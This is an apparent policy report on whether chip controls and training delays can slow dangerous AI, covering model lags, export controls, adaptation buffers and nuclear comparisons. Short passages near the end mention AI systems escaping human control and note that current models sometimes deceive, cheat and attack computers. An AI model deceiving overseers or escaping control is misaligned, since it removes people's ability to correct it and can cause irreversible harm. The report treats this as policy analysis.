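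How far Kimi K3 lags behind the frontier depends on the measure. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in July 2026 K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general ranking by Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. By that measure it had almost no lag. A week later, CAISI and AISI published results from 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

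An open-weight model can become dangerous before it scores as well as frontier models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments support their finding. In those experiments, described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

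### Models that fit on one gaming card

The lag for small models matters a great deal to hardware controls because these models can run on gaming computers, and governments could not realistically inspect every one. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

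Scores from 2026 suggest a lag near the upper end of that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. The model scored 144.9 on the ECI, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 (144.6), so it was about 11 months behind. The comparison is rough because Qwen's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151 and is for the version on Alibaba's servers. Compressing the model to 4 bits would make it slightly worse.

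Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer than the measured one because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. If tuning added 5 points to a small model's ECI score without making it better at anything else, the measured lag would be about four months too short, at 14 points a year. Small models also have less room to store facts. This may not show up on a reasoning test, but someone who needed obscure technical knowledge would soon notice it.

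| Models compared with the frontier | Date | Lag in months | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 by a stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese, general ability | 2023 to January 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| Open-weight, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
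| Open-weight, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Able to run on one gaming card | 2025 | 6 to 12 | Epoch AI |

### What the lags leave out

Most of these lags are measured from a closed model's release. Companies use their best models internally first and sometimes never release them, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer. A thief who stole an unreleased model would avoid the lag.

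Lags are also hard to compare across years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to test all models on the same set. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open-weight models have become much more useful relative to closed ones, even though the lag measured by Epoch AI has stayed at three to four months.

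A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the ECI in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rise about twice as fast as the earlier trend. At that speed, a model 8 points behind the frontier lags by less than four months, about half the lag that the same gap would have meant on the earlier trend.

The developers of the leading open-weight models also had large clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly six and ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The lags therefore measure how quickly well-equipped companies catch up when they can learn from the frontier. A group with 16 chips would take longer to train such a model, but can download one the day it is released.

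### What did the United States restrict?

The American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of physical restriction. They mainly target China and do not limit what anyone may train.

| Date | Change in the rules for China |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Ban on Nvidia's A100 and H100, and on equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 |
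| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| July 2025 | US government agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200 to approved customers |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting American chips in other countries |

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but calculated about as fast as the banned chips at the precisions used for AI. Nvidia could sell them legally until the government restricted them too a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so its success is poor evidence of what a complete ban would have done.

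Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's speed at 16-bit calculations but more memory. It is good for running models but poor for training them. The H200 is a much bigger concession because it calculates as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

The November 2026 rule is the Trump administration's biggest step towards tighter chip controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. It restricts Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres, requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and limits Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories.

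### What got through?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. Renting may have added more. In October 2026, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian site ServerNews citing the South China Morning Post, reported that remote access would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule came after that forecast and should lower the 2027 figure if the government enforces it.

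Enforcement has depended on political willingness to act as well as on detection. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, on its trade blacklist along with six other Southeast Asian businesses. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had stalled the listings for months and had paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department.

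### How large is China's compute gap?

Despite these leaks, China has far less computing power than the United States. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China. The figure for China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese chipmakers are far from closing the gap with Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, since export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding.

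Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. The campus has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, enough for about 195,000 H100s at the 1.47 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, so electricity is not the main problem. Huawei's chips do fewer calculations than H100s with the same power.

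Rhodium Group compared two policies by the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the government would stop smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraw the H200 licences, which would double the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. The results for 2030 depend heavily on China's own chip production:

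| Policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 17 | 5 |

### Did the controls work?

Critics of the controls point out that after four years of restrictions, Chinese companies publish models roughly half a year behind the best American ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others also argue that tighter controls would push China to build its own chips sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China, but the argument about China's incentives could still be right.

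Supporters of the controls point to the compute gap, which the controls affect directly. A country with less compute can still train a few good models, but it can run fewer copies of them and test fewer new ideas. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think these limits will matter much more if AI systems soon begin to build their successors. The controls may also have been slow to show an effect, because Chinese companies could train on chips they had bought before the rules tightened.

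A third possibility is that the controls slow Chinese developers down, but copying from the frontier hides the slowdown. Developers who can read published methods and distill stronger models do not need to repeat all the research behind that work. Their models would then stay a fairly steady distance behind the frontier, even if the developers would progress much more slowly without copying.

Suppose Chinese developers train with a seventh of the compute that American developers use, which matches the ratio of chip deliveries, and both have equally good methods. By the formula for waiting times, Chinese developers would reach each capability roughly 21 months later if methods improve 3× a year, and roughly 10 months later if methods improve 10× a year. The measured lags are mostly shorter, so something else is probably helping Chinese developers, possibly distillation, better engineering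 or tuning to benchmarks. Rented chips also narrow the real gap in compute.

Individual training runs show the same pattern. Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier, but scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). However, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently.

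The third possibility would be the most encouraging for a treaty. If a treaty stopped the frontier from advancing, developers elsewhere would soon have nothing better to copy and would have to rely on their own compute and research. Physical limits that applied to everyone might then delay them for much longer than export controls have delayed China.

### Can any comparison settle the question?

Measuring how chip controls affect the lag would require a comparison with a China that had faced no controls, which nobody can observe. Comparing the lag before and after each rule is a weak substitute, because companies stockpile chips when they expect a ban. Reasoning models and new Chinese competitors also changed the lag over the same period.

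The French company Mistral can buy any chips it can afford, yet most of the best open-weight models come from China. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls, because funding and the supply of engineers also matter and differ too much between the two countries.

If American companies blocked distillation while compute stayed the same, any growth in the Chinese lag would show how much distillation had contributed. But governments and companies are restricting both at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

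Unpublished tests give some indirect evidence of distillation. Distillation, which means training on a rival model's answers, should help most with the kinds of task those answers cover and less with unfamiliar ones. GLM-5.2's poor result on CAISI's programming test fits this pattern, but tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same result without distillation.

### Export rules before and after publication

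In June 2026 the American government tried to restrict access to models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Moonshot's Randy Xia later gave 1 July as Fable's release date, which may be when access resumed. The directive's legal basis is debatable, because someone who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives its answers but not its weights.

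The directive took effect quickly because one company controlled all access to the two models. Khawam argues that developers lose this control once they publish the weights, and that export rules can then work only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. The Commerce Department has little power over what a Chinese company publishes, but it can still restrict what the company needs before publishing, including chips, rented computing and access to American models.

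An order like the one in June does not affect stolen copies, even before publication. If the lags measured so far continue, people without a stolen copy would probably be able to download a model of similar ability within about a year.

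## Is the time gained useful, or does it only postpone the same outcome?

Controls on chips can delay the spread of a capability, but probably cannot prevent it forever. Some critics conclude that they are pointless. The argument has five steps:

1. Once someone has developed a capability, the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year.
2. Nobody can recall the copies of a model that has the capability.
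3. Governments cannot monitor every small group of chips.
4. Everyone who wants the capability will therefore get it eventually.
5. Delay only postpones the harm.

The argument that dangerous AI capabilities will eventually spread despite chip controls is mostly right. The compute needed for a given capability does fall, although the rate depends on how much research continues. Nobody can verify that an owner has deleted every copy of a model, and small models run on laptops that inspectors will never see. But the argument assumes that someone has already developed the capability. If a treaty prevented the first dangerous model, there would be nothing to copy or distill. "Eventually" can also mean anything from a few months, when a company publishes a comparable model, to more than a decade at the slowest estimated rates of progress.

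Delaying a capability can reduce the harm it does even if everyone eventually gets it, because the harm depends on the state of the world when it arrives. A model that can break into the software of 2026 is much less useful to a criminal in 2029 if developers have fixed the flaws by then. If nobody does anything in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm by a few years. Those years matter to the people who live through them, but they may not justify the controls.

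### Time to build defences

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. She wants governments to use this time to prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

A longer buffer reduces people's exposure if work on a defence starts before the capability spreads. Suppose the defence takes 36 months to build, and the capability spreads six months after the first warning. If work starts at the warning, people are exposed for 30 months. Controls that delay the spread by another year cut this to 18 months. But if nobody starts work until the capability has spread, people are exposed for 36 months with or without the controls.

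In this calculation, an earlier warning helps as much as a longer delay, and it restricts no one. So Toner also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more general account of what defenders can do once a capability has spread. They describe harm as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes some initial harm, and further damage follows. Most AI policy acts on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the later steps in three ways. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

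For an attack on a power grid, avoidance might include agreements between countries to prosecute hackers. Defence would include AI tools that detect and block intrusions, and remedy would include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. None of these measures depends on knowing which model the attackers used or where they got it, so they work equally well whether the model was stolen, downloaded or trained on a hidden cluster.

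Toner admits that adaptation is not guaranteed to work. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer for that ability. Some threats may also have no affordable defence, and a longer buffer would only postpone those.

### Do defenders use the time?

Software security is a good test because defenders had a clear head start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected users, many of whom were looking for flaws to fix. About five months later, anyone could download a model that built complete attacks without human help.

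Large companies seem to have used those months well. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was also finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, is a different story. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models have found there. These were the totals on 2 November:

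| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. Even if they made all those fixes after April, or about 90 a month, the remaining 4,458 would take another four years at that rate. The bottleneck is human work. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and the outside firms had looked at only a sixth of the candidates.

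The real backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check and some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell in November because many reports turned out to be duplicates. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes across 113 pieces of software, fewer than the number of withdrawn or duplicate findings. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings are real. It cites the widely used program curl, whose lead developer found that only one of five reported flaws was a genuine vulnerability.

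If VulnCheck is right, maintainers have fewer flaws to fix but waste more time sorting reports. In both cases people do the slow part of the work, and better models will not speed it up much until maintainers trust them to write and test the fixes. Users also have to install each fix. Until they do, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw, as Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox demonstrated.

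A longer buffer would help here because defenders know what to do but are running out of time. But each new frontier model adds to the flaws waiting to be fixed, so slowing the development of such models would help maintainers more than slowing only the spread of existing ones.

Biological defences have a different problem, which is that DNA screening has not been reliable. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This could stop an attacker who has an excellent AI adviser but no virus. But in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

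The US government has been slow to tighten DNA screening and has sometimes reversed course. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. By then, Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating them.

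Scientists and suppliers did better on their own. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that the software used to screen DNA orders no longer recognised them. They privately warned the software's makers, helped to improve it, and published the problem in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. This is how an adaptation buffer should be used. But few countries require DNA suppliers to screen orders, so an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't. Extra years will not fix this unless governments make screening mandatory, which they could already have done.

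### Resilience or nonproliferation?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should put resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, ahead of nonproliferation. They object to nonproliferation mainly because of the power it gives the state.

They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of predicted harm, puts the burden on those who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Serious nonproliferation for AI would do all three. It would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. As models became easier to build, governments would demand more powers, and they would do so again when the next dangerous technology arrived.

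Kapoor and Narayanan prefer how people dealt with earlier threats to computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download one, but defenders' widespread use of them has made software safer overall, although the early internet went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could knock out major websites.

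This precedent is encouraging for software, whose makers can test their own products before attackers do. It applies less well to biology, because once a fuzzer finds a flaw, a programmer can fix it in an afternoon, while a new pathogen may require a vaccine that takes months to develop and manufacture. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control access to some of these now.

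They also warn that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If a new method makes training much cheaper, the controls could fail suddenly, and a society that had neglected its defences would suffer more than one that had never relied on controls. That is a danger if politicians treat the controls as a solution, but it is a weaker objection to controls whose stated purpose is to give defenders a year or two.

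Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience has its own weakness, because it requires agencies, companies, hospitals and local governments to cooperate, and the American government has been bad at organising this. The slow repair of open-source software and the lack of rules on DNA screening support their pessimism. They also go too far when they say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Running a downloaded model has no such bottleneck, but training a frontier model still requires enormous numbers of chips from very few factories.

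The practical disagreement is fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think that tests before release could give defenders time. Toner also accepts limited delay, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and keep China from stealing American models.

### Rivalry between states

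When the worry is instead that a rival state will get ahead, a delay that affects every state equally leaves their order unchanged. It helps only if they use the time to reach an agreement or to make one easier to check. A few extra months would not be enough for verifying what data centres compute, which Harack, Trager and colleagues thought might take about five years of serious effort.

If controls hold back only one side, the other gains a lead, which it can use to work more carefully. But it can use that lead only once, and the American lead is short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies alone slowed down for longer than that, they would probably lose first place.

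Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this situation may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence, and the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

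If its rival is racing, a country does better to race too, because winning lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and puts that country in charge. If the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is far too much added risk to take for being in charge. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Mutual restraint can be stable, but each side needs good reason to expect it from the other.

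The numbers are invented, and real leaders may not believe them. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero will race no matter what the rival does. With more time, new evidence of danger could change such beliefs, and negotiators could build inspection systems. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They wanted the option of gaining time to be ready before governments needed it.

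### Losing control of AI

Toner leaves AI takeover out of her argument because societies have long experience with criminals who get better tools, but none with machines more capable than people. If an AI system escapes human control and does irreversible harm, nobody can adapt afterwards. The number of people who have the system may not matter, because a single copy could be enough to cause such harm, even at a careful company.

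This is why Barnett wants restraint before a dangerous model exists. He adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is. Even a trained model's test scores are a poor guide to how much risk it poses. Waiting also makes restraint harder politically, as economies come to depend on AI and the companies gain influence.

An unknown threshold is an awkward basis for policy, because a government could cite it in any year to justify a halt. Barnett proposes preparing for restraint now without yet imposing it. Registering chips, keeping their production concentrated and requiring AI companies to share more information would not stop anyone from training a model, but would give governments the means to halt training if they later decided to. Carlsmith also supports "building the brakes" and expects political will to change as AI transforms more of daily life.

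The time gained is useful only if it is long enough for the work people plan to do in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares this to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models sometimes deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

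The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, thinks the work will take much longer, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. Others would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects such enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains.

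He also expects that a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades, because methods would keep improving in secret. The waiting times calculated earlier for a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP are also a few years, three if methods improve 10× a year and six if they improve 3×. A delay of that length is enough for Amodei's plan but not for human enhancement, and it would end well before 2040 unless governments also slow research.

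The two reasons for delay are in tension. Amodei's researchers need models capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, while Barnett wants to stop before anyone trains a dangerous one. Developers could in principle halt just below the danger level and study the models they have, but nobody can locate that level. Stopping later would give researchers better evidence but raise the chance of training a dangerous model.

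### How much time does a training delay buy?

In a small example from November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls this a "very substantial" delay for a company in such a close race.

The six weeks may do little to delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that they will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods, with help from existing models, and then use those methods in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

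The group also estimated the effect of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out 14 days.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
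| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer period, the calculation generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. It used the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent support. Both estimates depend on that model's account of how AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has been able to test over the period that matters.

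A waiting period can gain more time than its own length because the delays accumulate. Each model starts helping with research later, so the next one also arrives later. Postponing one training run does not have this effect, and the company may catch up quickly. This suggests that a treaty that only postponed large training runs, without restricting research, would gain much less time than its duration. A lasting ban would gain more, since companies could not make up the missed runs while it was in force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research.

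Lifland recommends a longer waiting period and, preferably, a pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. He runs a company that a pause would hurt, but his concern about rivals is serious, and Lifland partly shares it. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

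### What does delay cost?

The most direct harm from delay is the loss of whatever good AI would have done in that time. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would soon prevent many of those deaths, each year of delay means that many people die who could have been saved.

Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that weighs this cost against safety. If safe superintelligence would save nearly everyone from ordinary causes of death, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today roughly as long as it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year. Carlsmith puts that chance at 0.75%, the 60 million deaths divided by about 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming people have 40 years left on average. For humanity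 as a whole, the reduction must instead exceed the yearly risk that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation's prospects. Carlsmith puts that risk at 0.1%.

Suppose the first year of extra safety research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before. Only the first year of delay is worthwhile by Bostrom's figure. Two years are worthwhile by Carlsmith's figure for individuals, with the third only breaking even, and five are worthwhile by his figure for humanity as a whole. The reductions are made up, but the calculation shows why the starting level of risk matters less than how fast safety work reduces it. A pause in which researchers learn nothing is not worthwhile even if AI is very dangerous. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years would be worth it in a well-coordinated world,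 especially if people give weight to future generations.

Delay can also concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI models without owning any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Rival states have no neutral body to do this. If American developers had to show an international agency how their new model works, they would expect the details to reach China. Carlsmith fears that governments would solve this by merging AI development into one project, or by letting the strongest country impose the rules on everyone else. The draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto each, which would already leave most of the world with little say. Published rules, independent oversight and an expiry date would reduce the danger, although everyone would then know when to prepare to race.

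The most serious drawback of a temporary hardware limit is the sudden jump in effective compute when it ends. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts three years, while methods improve 3× a year and the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5× a year in supervised data centres. When the ban ends, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could do a training run with about 420 times as much effective compute as before (27 from better methods × 16 from more chips). Without the ban, developers would have reached that point in several steps and could have tested the models at each one. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement in methods to 1.5× a year, the jump would still be about 53-fold, mostly because of the extra chips.

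Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit in stages and requiring evidence of safety at each stage, which is close to what Carlsmith recommends. They could also restrict chip production, though this would greatly hurt everyone who uses AI. Neither measure would help if the treaty collapsed in a political crisis, when the parties would have the most reason to hurry.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

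Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that delay can achieve a lot without being permanent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than 60 years later there are nine. During that time the superpowers set up a hotline, limited their arsenals and learned to inspect each other's weapons, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built.

Knowledge of bomb design also spread during those decades. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. They could not have built it without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states could guard and inspectors could measure. Chips are a similar constraint for someone who knows how to train a frontier model but has no data centre.

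Fissile material has remained hard to make, which is Toner's main reason for treating AI differently. The contrast is a little less sharp than she suggests, because enriching uranium did become easier. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the older method needed, and they fit into buildings that are much easier to hide. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, the amount of uranium in a bomb did not fall by a factor of three or ten every year.

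Stolen AI models leave governments less time to respond than stolen nuclear designs did. With Khan's stolen designs, Pakistan still needed about ten years and a large industrial plant to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Other governments had those years to act, whether or not they used them well. Someone who steals a finished AI model can run it the same day on a rented server and give away copies without losing the original. A stolen training method is closer to Khan's designs, because the thief still has to get the chips.

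Enforcement would also be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Most people never need enriched uranium, so a state that hides some attracts suspicion, whereas millions of people and companies have good reasons to use AI chips. Even the nuclear regime has required decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military strikes. Barnett accepts that an AI treaty might also need a credible threat of force.

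Another difference is that a superintelligence might endanger the government that built it. A government decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, so building them can look like a gain in security. A government that believed it could not control a superintelligence would have a reason not to build one, even if no rival could stop it. Restraint would then be easier to sustain than nuclear disarmament has been, but only among governments that held this belief.
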